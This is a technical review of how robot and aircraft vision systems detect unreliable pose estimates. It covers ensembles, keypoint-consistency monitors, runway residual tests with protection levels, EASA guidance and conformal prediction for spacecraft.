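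Candidate poses can also come from a single network's past errors. In *Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability*, Sarowar and Kim (2026) studied FoundationPose, a pose estimator that outputs no uncertainty. Its estimates passed the usual test, an ADD below 10% of the object's diameter, in 99.7% of scenes, but simulated grasps planned on them succeeded in only 79.1%. For each new image, they found the 64 most similar training images, drew 16 of the errors FoundationPose had made on them, and applied those errors to the new estimate. Choosing the grasp that worked best across the resulting poses raised success to 85.9%, about the same as planning on the true pose. The method depends on having similar images with known poses, so it is least trustworthy on an image that resembles none of them.

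### Ensembles of multi-stage estimators

Wursthorn and colleagues built a full deep ensemble from ten copies of SurfEmb. SurfEmb's network matches image pixels to points on an object's surface, then a PnP solver computes the pose and a further step refines it. They scored calibration by comparing predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, for example by checking whether 30% of true values fell below the 30th percentile of the predicted distribution. A perfect match scores 100%.

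On a set of industrial parts, the network's raw output scored 96.0%, while the orientations scored 88.5% after the solver and 79.6% after refinement. On household objects, the orientations scored 80.6% after the solver and 69.3% after refinement, and the refined positions scored only 33.6%. Refinement may pull ten different starting poses towards the same nearby answer, which would shrink their spread without removing an error they share. Wursthorn and colleagues suggest building the solver into the network or calculating how errors pass through it.

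How rotations were represented also affected the result. On the industrial parts, the unrefined orientations scored 90.5% as axis-angle vectors but 76.7% as quaternions, probably because a separate standard deviation for each of the four numbers describes the spread of quaternions poorly.

These scores cover only objects with at least 10% of their surface visible, the same limit as in training, so they do not measure how the ensemble responds to unfamiliar conditions.

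### When every network is wrong in the same way

Suppose the digital model of a mug is 5% too large, and an engineer uses it to render training images for ten networks. With a single camera, the networks infer distance from apparent size, so all ten will place a real mug 60 cm away at about 63 cm. Their predictions agree closely, so the monitor accepts them, and the gripper closes about 3 cm beyond the mug's true position. Adding more networks trained on the same images would not help.

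*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that an ensemble with closely correlated members gives low uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this in independently trained networks, which had different weights but computed nearly the same function and continued to agree on shifted data, where their errors grew. The problem may worsen as networks grow, since *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) argues that a large model already behaves like an ensemble internally, which leaves less disagreement between large models.

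Even when networks disagree, how much they disagree may reflect their random starting weights rather than what they failed to learn. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses this effect, which is easiest to follow in a linear model. Training changes the weights only along directions that occur in the training inputs, so each model keeps its starting weights along every other direction. If these have a standard deviation of α, and a new input extends a distance r in the untrained directions, the predictions have a standard deviation of αr. The reported uncertainty therefore grows with unfamiliarity, but it also doubles when α is doubled, without any change in the data.

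By the same reasoning, models that all start from the same pretrained weights would not disagree in those directions. Wursthorn and colleagues started their networks from random weights instead of the usual pretrained ones. This left average accuracy unchanged on the industrial parts and slightly reduced it on the household objects.

Shi and colleagues' evidence is mixed on whether using different training data remedies this. Two networks with different designs but the same training images beat the sampled-keypoint method by 0.10 in rank correlation. Two with the same design but images from different rendering software beat it by 0.09, and two that differed in both respects beat it by 0.13. Adding a third network to that last pair lowered the correlation from 0.68 to 0.62. All of the training images were rendered from the same 3D models, so an error in one of those models would have affected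 every network.

### Passes, memory and distillation

An ensemble of K networks needs K sets of weights and K passes per image. PoseNet has 50 MB of weights and takes 5 milliseconds per image, so ten PoseNets run one after another would need 500 MB and 50 milliseconds. *ELLIPSE* (2026), a paper on robot path planning, dismisses both dropout and ensembles as too slow for real-time use because they need several passes.

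That objection does not apply to every use of dropout. Kendall and Cipolla placed it only near the end of the network, so the 21 convolutional layers ran once and only the final layers ran repeatedly. Forty samples took 5.4 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 5 milliseconds for a single ordinary pass, and needed no extra memory. They also tried dropout after every convolutional layer, but this made the estimates about 10% less accurate. HydraNet similarly saves time by sharing its body among the heads. The drawback of both methods is that errors in the shared layers affect every prediction.

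Extra passes may also change few decisions. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares ways for a robot to decide whether to act or defer, using classifiers rather than pose networks. On one set of first-person videos, dropout led to the same decision about 98% of the time as a score based on class probabilities from a single ordinary pass. A pose regressor doesn't output class probabilities, so it can't use that score, but dispersion thresholding also needs only one pass.

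Distillation reduces the computation needed on the robot by replacing a trained ensemble with a single network that learns to reproduce the ensemble's average prediction and spread. Wursthorn and colleagues cite earlier work in which this gave uncertainty comparable to the ensemble's. The new network's spread, like any learned spread, is unconstrained in conditions missing from its training images. However, distillation needs no true poses, because the ensemble supplies the targets. Engineers could therefore include unlabelled images of fog, glare or dirty lenses, and the new network would learn whatever disagreement the ensemble shows on them.

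## Tabletop objects: checking whether predicted keypoints agree with each other

A keypoint network predicts all of an object's keypoints in one pass, and a rigid object allows only certain arrangements of them. Suppose the network marks the eight corners of a cereal box. That gives 16 image coordinates, but a pose has only six degrees of freedom. Three corners narrow the pose to a few candidates, and each candidate determines where the other five corners must appear. If the network misplaces one corner, usually no pose fits all eight. Meta Pose, a monitor that Chan introduced in 2026, uses such mismatches to estimate the probability that a pose is wrong, without a second network or repeated passes.

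Some errors cause no misfit. For example, if the network labels the corners as though the box faced the other way, all eight points fit the reversed pose perfectly. In a least-squares fit to eight keypoints with independent Gaussian errors of equal size, about 6/16 of the squared error shifts the pose and 10/16 remains as misfit. These two parts are statistically independent, so the misfit can be used to estimate how noisy the keypoints are in an image, but not the actual error in that particular pose. The noise estimate is still useful because noise varies a great deal between images, for instance when something hides half of the box.

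### Why a direct regressor has nothing to compare

PoseNet outputs seven numbers, and normalising the quaternion leaves six degrees of freedom, exactly as many as a pose has, so there are no redundant outputs to check for consistency. The matrix A has ten entries, but they don't provide a consistency check either, because any ten numbers form a valid A and none of them corresponds to a place in the image that a monitor could check.

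Sattler, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression*, trained PoseNet and a later regressor on images from a ride up an escalator. They then tested both networks on images from the neighbouring escalator going down, with the camera still facing upwards. Both networks placed the test cameras on or close to the path of the training ride, so the poses were valid but on the wrong escalator. A conventional method that matches image points to 3D points handled the same test. It collects up to 200 matches, which give up to 400 image coordinates for the six unknowns of the pose, so a pose on the wrong escalator would have left many points visibly out of place.

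A monitor for a direct regressor therefore has to bring in evidence from elsewhere, such as a second network or the object's outline.

### From keypoints to a failure probability

Chan used a keypoint network from *Semantic keypoint-based pose estimation from single RGB frames* (Schmeckpeper, Osteen and colleagues, 2022). The peak height of each keypoint's heatmap serves as a confidence score, which tends to be low when something hides the keypoint. The PnP solver then fits poses to many small random subsets of the keypoints and keeps the pose that fits the most keypoints, so one misplaced keypoint doesn't necessarily make the result wrong.

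Meta Pose computes three groups of features from this output:

- **Pairwise distances.** These are the distances in the image between every two keypoints, multiplied by the object's estimated distance from the camera. A mug twice as far away has keypoints half as far apart, and the multiplication cancels this effect.
- **Reprojection error.** The monitor projects the 3D keypoints into the image using the estimated pose and measures how far each one lands from its predicted location.
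- **Keypoint uncertainty.** This is one minus the confidence, for each keypoint separately.

A fuller version also draws the object at its estimated pose and uses the drawing for two more checks. The first runs the keypoint network on the drawing and compares the results with the keypoints in the photograph. The second finds the object's outline in the photograph with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation network, and measures how closely the drawn outline matches it.

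Logistic regression turns the features f₁ to f_N into a failure probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁f₁ + … + w_Nf_N + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that labelled failures get high probabilities and correct poses get low ones. The probability p is 50% when the expression in the inner brackets is 0, and 88% when it is 2.

The pairwise distances don't suit this formula well, because the distance between two corners depends on which way the box faces, and a weighted sum of distances can't compute what each one should be at the estimated pose. Training can set the weights to flag views of an object that tend to produce errors, but that is different from detecting inconsistency.

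### Results on LINEMOD Occluded

LINEMOD Occluded consists of 1,214 images of a cluttered table with eight annotated objects, including a toy cat, a drill and a bottle of glue. Chan split the images into five parts, then fitted the classifier on each part in turn and tested it on the other four. Only rotation errors counted as failures. The network's rotation estimates were off by more than 5° in 51% of cases and by more than 10° in 20%.

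One competing method rejected a pose when the confidence of its least confident keypoint fell below a threshold. The other came from *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023). The paper uses conformal prediction to draw a region around each keypoint that contains its true location at a chosen rate. Chan sampled 50 poses from these regions and gave a logistic regression the mean, variance and maximum of their angles from the estimated pose. The runtimes include pose estimation.

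| Monitor | AUROC, errors above 5° | AUROC, errors above 10° | Runtime per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest keypoint confidence | 0.663 | 0.796 | 330 ms |
| Conformal keypoints | 0.712 | 0.819 | 2,030 ms |
| Meta Pose | 0.830 | 0.905 | 374 ms |
| Meta Pose with rendering and masks | 0.827 | 0.910 | 1,220 ms |

Meta Pose clearly ranks failures best for the computation it needs. Its probabilities are also close to the observed failure rates, though slightly overconfident at 5°. But the results for separate groups of features show that the comparison with raw confidence makes the geometric features look more useful than they are.

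| Features given to the classifier | AUROC, above 5° | AUROC, above 10° |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise distances | 0.786 | 0.798 |
| Reprojection error | 0.785 | 0.888 |
| Keypoint uncertainty | 0.798 | 0.885 |
| All three (Meta Pose) | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| Keypoints on the rendering | 0.732 | 0.797 |
| Mask outline | 0.777 | 0.862 |

Replacing a simple threshold on the confidence scores with a classifier that could weight each keypoint separately raised the results from 0.663 and 0.796 to 0.798 and 0.885. This gain is about four fifths of Meta Pose's advantage over the threshold. A keypoint on the far side of an object probably has low confidence even when the pose is right, and a fitted weight can discount it, whereas the threshold depends on whichever keypoint is worst. Checking agreement between keypoints improves the results further, but an engineer who already has confidence scores and some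 labelled images would get most of the benefit from fitting a classifier to the scores.

Occlusion accounts for many of the failures. Among objects less than 20% hidden, 9% of poses were off by more than 10°, compared with 91% among objects at least 80% hidden. The published rates imply that a monitor using only each object's occlusion band, out of five, would have an AUROC over all objects of about 0.64 for errors above 5° and 0.77 for errors above 10°. The confidence threshold does only slightly better. Meta Pose does clearly better, so it must detect more than the amount of occlusion.

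Chan also concludes that Meta Pose becomes more reliable as occlusion increases, partly because its F1 score exceeds 95% on the most hidden objects at the 10° tolerance. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are genuine. But 91% of the poses for these objects are wrong at that tolerance, so rejecting every one would also score 95%.

### Which objects stay hard

At the 5° tolerance, the holepuncher (0.754) and the can (0.773) had the lowest AUROC, and the eggbox (0.914) had the highest. Much of this difference seems to come from how far the failures exceeded the tolerance. Errors between 5° and 10° made up 87% of the holepuncher's 730 failures and 82% of the can's, but 47% of the eggbox's. An error of 5.5° is hard for a monitor to distinguish from one of 4.5°. If an object spans 60 pixels, turning it by 5° in the image plane moves the points at its edge by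 only 2.6 pixels, and the 1° between those two errors moves them by about half a pixel.

The drill is an exception to this pattern. Most of its failures were also marginal, yet Meta Pose scored 0.859 and conformal keypoints scored slightly higher, at 0.873. Conformal keypoints also scored higher on the drill at 10°, by 0.915 to 0.897. The drill had only 43 failures at that tolerance, so each fifth of the data contained about nine from which to learn the weights. The conformal monitor has only three features to weight, which may help when there are so few examples.

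The rarity of failures also affects how well the monitor would work in use. For the drill and the holepuncher at 10°, the published accuracy and F1 scores imply that Meta Pose caught about half of the failures and about half of its alarms were false. Accepting every pose would have been slightly more accurate for both objects.

The duck's result is harder to explain. It had 338 failures above 10°, ample for training, but its AUROC was 0.801, the lowest of the eight. Conformal keypoints scored 0.632. Perhaps the duck's keypoints often agree on a wrong pose, which would leave both methods with little evidence of the error.

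### Checking the whole object

Keypoints cover only a few places on an object. *G6D* (2026), which describes a pose solver for colour and depth images, points out that a pose with a low reprojection error may not fit everything visible. Its solver therefore also compares the silhouette of each candidate pose with the segmented object.

MaskVal, the earlier check by Quentin and Goehring, uses only the silhouette. Its certainty score is the area where the drawn silhouette and the segmented object overlap, divided by the total area they cover. When the edge of the image cuts off more than a fifth of the object, MaskVal reduces the score in proportion. The score provides an external check on their pose network, GDR-Net, a regressor that outputs no uncertainty of its own.

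On 10,000 synthetic test images, the score's rank correlation with the true error was 0.72 for car antennas and 0.70 for door handles, compared with 0.58 and 0.56 for disagreement between two pose networks. Quentin and Goehring also set the thresholds on synthetic images, and nearly every attempt on the real conveyor belt still succeeded, so the check worked across at least one change of domain. However, for the same permitted error of 15 mm, the required overlap was 80% for an antenna and only 45% for a handle, so a new part needs a new threshold.

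A silhouette also loses information. A can has the same outline after any turn about its long axis, even if its label now faces backwards, and Quentin and Goehring acknowledge that even a perfect mask would not reveal the exact pose error. Occlusion can also cause a correct pose to be rejected. If a book covers half of a correctly located object, the segmented area is half of the drawn silhouette and the overlap score is 50%. With an antenna, that score would make the robot move and take another photograph instead of grasping it. *G6D* reduces this problem by combining the overlap score with the share of the segmented area that the silhouette covers, which is 100% here.

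In Chan's tests, outline features added nothing to the keypoint features at 5° and very little at 10°, while rendering and segmentation more than tripled the runtime. These tests don't show how well MaskVal works, because Chan measured distances between outlines instead of overlap and took the outlines from a general-purpose network, whereas Quentin and Goehring trained their network on the parts in question.

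With a depth camera, a monitor can check how well a 3D model of the object fits the measured surface. Schneider, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Back Error Sources to Explain and Mitigate Pose Estimation Failures*, estimate a pose by moving the model until it lines up with the measured points. A small network then predicts from the quality of the fit whether a grasp will succeed. Its inputs include the share of model points that lie within one or two centimetres of a measured point. In simulation, the network instead predicted whether the pose error exceeded a threshold, and it was right 92% of the time. After training on 252 real grasps, it correctly predicted the outcome of 80.5% of 108 others.

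Schneider and colleagues also use a rejection to choose what the robot does next. A second classifier uses the measured points to classify the likely cause as occlusion, sensor noise or a bad starting guess. The robot then moves the camera, repairs the point cloud or searches for a better starting guess. In 20 real scenes for each cause, this raised the rate of successful grasps from 10% to 70% under occlusion, from 15% to 80% with noise, and from 0% to 55% with a bad starting guess.

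### One table, seen from many sides

Meta Pose learned its weights from labelled images of the same table on which Chan tested it. Heidelberg University's *Occlusion Dataset* (2018) reports that all the images come from one scene of the older LINEMOD collection, in which researchers annotated eight more objects. The test images therefore show the same clutter as the images used to fit the weights, and probably the same lighting.

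Chan treats the five parts as independent because the photographers spread their viewpoints evenly, an argument that Yang and Pavone also make. Even spacing prevents near-identical video frames from ending up on both sides of the split, but the frames on both sides still show the same table. If the can usually hides the cat from one side of the table, the classifier can use the pairwise distances to recognise that view and learn that the cat's pose tends to be wrong from there. This rule would no longer work after someone moved the can.

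The results therefore support failure detection under familiar kinds of occlusion, not detection of unseen conditions. A new condition such as glare could affect Meta Pose in two ways. It could scatter the keypoints and raise the reprojection error, and the monitor might well respond, because a large misfit suggests a failure whatever the lighting. It could also lower every confidence score without making the locations less accurate, and weights fitted under the old lighting would then produce false alarms. A monitor could instead compare the misfit with the accuracy reported for the keypoints, as some runway systems do, which requires no labelled failures.

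A monitor fitted to one kind of image disturbance can perform much worse on another. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, studied a network that turns camera images and instructions directly into robot actions. They fitted a logistic regression to the network's internal activations to recognise the moments before a failure, using simulated runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the image. The regression's AUROC was 0.972 on failed runs with the same kind of rectangle, but only 0.689 when the image shifted about instead. Geometric features may well transfer better than activations, but nobody has shown that for Meta Pose.

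An experimenter could use existing images to fit the classifier under one kind of lighting and test it under others. *Datasets*, the catalogue of the BOP benchmark for object pose, lists one collection of 21 objects photographed on four tablecloths under five kinds of lighting, and another of three moving objects under eight kinds.

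## Aircraft landing: testing runway predictions against the known runway

Chan's monitor had to learn from labelled failures how much disagreement between keypoints is suspicious. A landing system can instead calculate that limit if its network also predicts how accurate each keypoint is. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, developed at Stanford with Airbus. Its network locates the four corners of the runway and predicts a standard deviation for each coordinate. A PnP solver computes the aircraft's pose from the corners, and a test borrowed from satellite navigation checks how well the pose fits them.

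### From the image to a pose

The network produces a coarse heatmap for each corner. It converts the heatmap's values into probabilities that sum to one, then averages the cells' positions, weighted by those probabilities. If column 3 has a probability of 70% and column 4 has 30%, the horizontal coordinate is 3.3. This operation, called soft argmax, can locate a corner to within a fraction of a cell. A separate layer predicts the standard deviations, which the network learns through a likelihood loss.

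In fitting the pose, the solver divides each coordinate's misfit by its standard deviation, so that doubtful corners count for less.

### Deriving the test

A satellite receiver measures its distance to several satellites and solves for four unknowns, namely its three position coordinates and its clock error. With five or more satellites, the measurements can be inconsistent. Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM) raises an alarm when the inconsistency is larger than ordinary noise would explain, for instance because a satellite's clock has jumped.

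Four runway corners give eight image coordinates, and a pose has six unknowns, so two numbers are left for checking. Near the fitted pose, a small change in pose moves the coordinates in proportion. After division by the standard deviations, this gives

z = Hβ + v

where z holds the eight coordinates relative to their projected positions, β is the change in pose, H is an 8×6 matrix of slopes, and v is noise with a standard deviation of one in every direction. Fitting the pose removes everything that some β could explain. What remains is the residual r, which lies in the two directions that no change of pose can reach. If the noise is Gaussian, r consists of two independent standard Gaussian numbers, a and b, and the test statistic is

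T = a² + b²

This has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The probability that T exceeds a threshold t is the probability that the point (a, b) falls outside a circle of radius √t, which is exp(−t/2). Setting this equal to the permitted false alarm rate α gives

t = −2 ln α

For α = 0.001, the threshold is 13.8. At 30 images a second, that means about 1.8 false alarms a minute on average. Errors in consecutive images tend to be similar, so the false alarms would come in bursts. With α = 0.00001, the threshold rises to 23.0 and a false alarm occurs about once every 56 minutes on average.

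Unlike this test, the algorithm printed in the paper rejects the pose if the chi-squared density at T is above a threshold. With two degrees of freedom, the density is ½ exp(−T/2), which is highest when the corners fit perfectly, so the printed rule would reject the best fits and accept the worst. The paper's text describes the standard test, which rejects large values of T, and the calculations here use that version.

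For an aircraft facing straight down the runway, one of the two spare numbers compares the apparent width of the far edge with that of the near edge, and the other compares the tilt of the two edges. The solver can usually fit other errors in the corners by changing the pose.

### Results on runway images

The images came from LARD, a public collection of landing views, with 10,093 used for training and 1,261 for validation. The original collection relied on Google Earth for its synthetic images and covered only airports with a single runway (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026, *LARD 2.0*). Valentin and colleagues cropped each image to 224×224 pixels around the runway, halving the resolution first if the runway did not fit. In use, another network would have to find the runway before cropping.

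They compared soft argmax with a conventional output layer on three standard image networks. The table gives the mean error, measured in pixels of the cropped image.

| Network | Conventional output layer | Soft argmax |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 | 0.65 |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 | 0.50 |

All the models ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. The remaining experiments used ResNet18 with soft argmax, whose predicted standard deviations were typically about one pixel. This agrees with its measured error, because Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of one pixel have a mean size of 0.80 pixels.

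The predictions were well calibrated but slightly overconfident, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing every standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use. The training loss may explain part of the overconfidence. As printed, it gives the term that rewards small standard deviations twice its proper weight, so a network that minimised it exactly would predict standard deviations 29% too small. The doubled weight could be a misprint, however.

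A 20% correction has a large effect on the test's false alarm rate. If the true errors are 1.2 times as large as predicted, T is 1.44 times as large as it should be, and the false alarm rate at a threshold of 13.8 rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. At 30 images a second, that is about 15 false alarms a minute instead of 1.8.

On the validation images, the distribution of T closely matched the chi-squared curve. But at α = 0.001, only one or two false alarms would be expected in 1,261 images, so this sample provides little evidence about the tail, where the threshold lies. Gaussian noise may be a poor assumption there. Klushyn and colleagues, who worked on YOLO-Pose models, note that hidden objects, ambiguous points and labelling mistakes can make large keypoint errors more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts. They offer an alternative calibration with a Student-t distribution, which allows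 for more large errors. If the errors followed that distribution, the chi-squared threshold would no longer be exact.

The validation images were also chosen at random, so many probably show runways that the network had seen in training. Bougacha and colleagues avoid this in the new version of LARD by using different airports for training and testing.

### A far end in the wrong place

To test fault detection, Valentin and colleagues simulated a mistake they had seen the network make, in which it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. They applied the same shift to all the validation images and recalculated T. The new values were clearly separated from the original ones, though the paper plots the two distributions without giving a detection rate.

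The test may do worse from some viewpoints. For example, a camera with a focal length of 7,350 pixels might view a runway 50 metres wide and 3 km long from 1 km before its near end and 150 metres up. Moving the far end 184 metres closer lowers it in the image by about 13 pixels, but the view from an aircraft about 2 metres lower and pitched slightly differently would be nearly the same. The remaining evidence is the width of the far edge, which is 96 pixels instead of 92. With one-pixel noise, a rough calculation suggests that the test would detect this fault in only about one image in three at α = 0.001. The fault would do little harm because it barely changes the estimated position, and if it persisted, the test could detect it in later images.

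### Why the predicted standard deviations are not enough

Valentin and colleagues advise against relying on a simpler monitor that rejects a pose whenever the network predicts large standard deviations, because these predictions, like other learned spreads, may be far too small on unfamiliar images. The residual test can still catch a badly wrong corner if the other corners contradict it.

However, T also depends on the predicted standard deviations. Suppose fog scatters the corners enough that T would be 50 with standard deviations of one pixel. If the fog leads the network to predict three pixels instead for every coordinate, T falls to 5.6 and the pose passes. Passing it is statistically correct, since the scatter is no larger than the network predicted, but the pose may be too inaccurate for landing. The system therefore also needs a limit on the pose's uncertainty.

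By the paper's own analysis, larger standard deviations reduce T and let more faults through. The paper nevertheless says that slightly overestimating the standard deviations is safer because it keeps the test sensitive to faults.

### Errors that fit another pose

As with the reversed cereal box, errors that together match another valid pose leave no misfit for the test to detect. If all four corners shift in the image by the same amount, for example, the solver can account for the shift with a small turn of the camera, and the corners can fit even though the pose is wrong. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test gets weaker as the errors at different corners become more correlated.

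A runway of the same shape would have this effect. Suppose an airport has two identical parallel runways 300 metres apart, and an aircraft is lined up with the left-hand one. The network that finds the runway mistakenly crops the image around the right-hand one, and the second network marks its corners accurately. The solver, which has the coordinates of the left-hand runway, calculates that the aircraft is 300 metres to the left of its course. All four corners fit, so T is small and the pose passes. An autopilot that corrected the apparent error would steer the aircraft to the wrong runway.

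If the crop contained both runways, the test could accept a runway that does not exist. Suppose each corner's heatmap gave equal weight to the corresponding corners of the two runways. Soft argmax would average them and put all four predicted corners on the ground midway between the runways. Since the runways are parallel and level with each other, the averaged corners would have the right shape, and the prediction would pass the test.

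The original LARD images could not reveal either problem because each airport had only one runway. Bougacha and colleagues note that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. Their new version of LARD has about 110,000 images from five image generators and covers 260 airports, many with several runways.

The test also assumes the recorded runway coordinates are correct. Bougacha and colleagues started from an open database of runway corners and found that its positions were typically a few metres off, or more where markings had been repainted. An error that moved all the corners together would shift the estimated position by the same distance without raising T.

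A method with formal guarantees has a similar limitation. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) divides the possible aircraft positions and pitch angles into small regions, calculates which pixels a runway could occupy from each one, and identifies the regions that match the image. If a neural network's estimate lies outside these matching regions, the system replaces it with a value from the centre of the matching set instead of rejecting it. The error bound holds only if nothing else in the image resembles a runway, so a visible parallel runway would invalidate it.

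### Protection levels

A pose estimate can pass the residual test and still contain an error. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large that error could be. The result is called a protection level, a bound on the pose error that holds with a stated probability even if the test has missed a fault. The operator sets an alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the manoeuvre. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system reports that it is unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments. For example, if the alert limit for height were 10 metres, a protection level of 24 metres would make the estimate unusable, even if the estimate happened to be accurate.

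If every corner can be wrong by any amount, the errors could match any pose, so no bound is possible. The method therefore considers a list of fault hypotheses, each specifying which keypoints may be wrong and leaving enough others to determine the pose. A full pose needs at least three keypoints, so with four corners the method can allow for only one faulty corner at a time.

The integrity risk budget is the permitted probability that an error exceeds the protection level without an alarm. In the case study, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues set it at 1 in 100,000 and gave half to ordinary noise and half to faults. For each component of the pose, such as height, the protection level is

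protection level = gλ + kσ

The term kσ allows for noise, where σ is the standard deviation of that pose component. The multiplier k is 4.56 because a Gaussian error exceeds 4.56 standard deviations in either direction about 5 times in a million.

The term gλ accounts for a missed fault. The case study assumes that each corner has a 1 in 10,000 probability of being faulty, or about 4 in 10,000 for any of the four. The test can then miss 1.25% of faults without exceeding the other half of the budget. The test uses a threshold of 23.0, the value for α = 0.00001. At this threshold, a fault that leaves a residual of length 7 goes undetected about 1.25% of the time, so λ is about 7. The factor g is the largest pose error that a fault can cause per unit of residual, across all corners and fault directions.

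The case study uses the same runway and camera position as the earlier 184-metre example, with one-pixel noise. If the network places one of the near corners 50 pixels too far out, the near edge appears 418 pixels wide instead of 368, as it would if the runway were 880 metres away rather than 1,000. Only the far edge is inconsistent with the shorter distance, because it would be 95 pixels wide from the closer position and is actually 92. That mismatch leaves a residual of length roughly 2, which adds only about 4 to T. The test would almost always accept this pose, even though it is 120 metres too close along the runway and about 20 metres too low.

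This makes g about 60 metres for distance along the runway, so the fault term is about 420 metres, while noise contributes less than 20 metres. The published protection level is over 400 metres, consistent with this estimate. The table shows how the protection level changes with distance, the number of keypoints and whether another instrument supplies the aircraft's orientation.

| Distance to runway | Keypoints | Orientation | Protection level along the runway |
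|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 | Estimated | Over 700 m |
| 2 km | 4 | Supplied | Under 140 m |
| 1 km | 4 | Estimated | Over 400 m |
| 1 km | 20 | Estimated | About 32 m |
| 1 km | 30 | Estimated | Under 26 m |

The bounds on sideways position and height were much tighter, at 24 to 52 metres when the full pose was estimated. Supplying the orientation reduced them at 2 km to about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres in height. This calculation treats the supplied orientation as exact, so a real system would have to add the error of the instrument that measured it.

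Adding keypoints along the runway's edges averages out noise and makes it harder for one faulty keypoint to change the pose without contradicting the others. When the number of keypoints n is large, the noise term shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) and the fault term in proportion to n^(−3/4). These rates assume that the keypoints' errors are independent. If a network misjudges a whole edge of the runway, keypoints added along that edge will have the same error.

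The fault probabilities also assume that corners fail independently. On that assumption, two fail together in about 6 images in 100 million, which is negligible beside the budget of 1 in 100,000 for undetected dangerous errors. But the misplaced far end in the 2025 paper involved two corners at once. If the network made that mistake in one image in 10,000, the calculation would leave out a kind of fault ten times as common as the whole budget allows. The residual test would catch only some of these faults. Two corners have four coordinates and the residual has only two dimensions, so some combinations of errors don't change the residual.

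The case study may also assume too little noise. It assumes that keypoints have a standard deviation of one pixel in a 4,000×3,000-pixel image, whereas the network in the 2025 paper achieved about one pixel in its small crops. From 1 km away, the case-study runway would be about 830 pixels tall and would have to be shrunk at least fourfold to fit such a crop. One pixel in the crop would then equal at least four in the full image. Because protection levels are proportional to the standard deviation, they would also be at least four times as large. A system could avoid this by examining each corner again at full resolution.

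Beyer Bruvik and colleagues present the case study as an illustration. They state that operational use requires bounding the real network's fault rate and validating its predicted uncertainties, and they leave tests on LARD images to future work. Engineers can estimate fault rates for satellite navigation from historical records, but equivalent records do not yet exist for runway networks.

### What European guidance asks for

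In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system should work, and to monitor whether it stays within them. The relevant objectives ask for a system that can:

- monitor whether its inputs are within the domain, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution";
- monitor whether its outputs are within specified performance boundaries;
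- indicate its confidence in each output, based on measurements or a calculation of uncertainty, and monitor whether that confidence is within specified limits.

A further objective asks applicants to record the results of this monitoring.

The residual test and protection levels address the output and confidence objectives. They do not check whether an image comes from familiar conditions, so the input objective needs a separate monitor. Checking that brightness, contrast and distance are each within their permitted ranges would not be enough, because the combination could still have been rare or absent in training. In these objectives, the guidance does not prescribe a detection method or an acceptable false alarm rate, though the runway tests by Dario and colleagues showed that either could determine whether the system is usable.

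LARD 2.0 gives an example of an operational design domain. The aircraft is between 280 and 6,000 metres from the runway threshold, within 3° of the centreline, and on a descent path between 1.8° and 5.2°. The roll limit decreases from 30° at long range to 10° near the runway. The domain covers only good weather, partly because some of the image generators cannot simulate other conditions.

A monitor could reject any estimated pose outside this cone, but the check would not reliably catch the wrong-runway error. With runways 300 metres apart, the false pose is 2.9° from the centreline at 6 km, just inside the limit. If the aircraft stayed on its original course, the angle would grow to 8.5° at 2 km and the monitor would reject the pose. But if the autopilot followed the false pose from 6 km, the aircraft would be lined up with the wrong runway by 2 km, and its estimated pose would be near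 the middle of the cone. An independent position from satellite navigation, even one accurate only to 50 metres, would reveal the mistake.

EASA describes its 2024 concept paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue that extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or be absent. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026. Separately, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act.

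## Spacecraft approach: error guarantees that fail when images change

The runway test gets its threshold from a formula that assumes Gaussian keypoint errors with correctly predicted standard deviations. Conformal prediction needs neither assumption, because it sets the threshold from errors on labelled images. However, those images must be representative of the ones the system will process in use, which is difficult to arrange in space.

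A spacecraft that refuels satellites or removes debris must know its target's pose to approach safely, and a dead satellite sends no signals to help. Designers often choose a single camera for this because it is small, light and needs little power, as Pauly, Rharbaoui and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Deep Learning-Based Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2023). Labelled photographs from orbit are scarce, so pose-estimation networks learn from synthetic images and are much less accurate on real ones.

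### Calibration by rank

Conformal prediction scores how badly a proposed answer fits a trained network's output. The answer might be a class label, a person's future position or a pose. An engineer takes n labelled calibration images from outside the training set and computes the score of the correct answer for each. If α is the permitted miss rate, the threshold τ is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these scores, where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 999 and α = 0.1, τ is the 900th smallest. For a new image, the system returns every answer that scores τ or less.

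The correct answer for the new image also has a score, though nobody can compute it without knowing the answer. If the image comes from the same source as the other 999, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The returned set contains the correct answer if the rank is 900 or lower, which happens with 90% probability. The argument depends only on ranks, so it holds for any network, however inaccurate.

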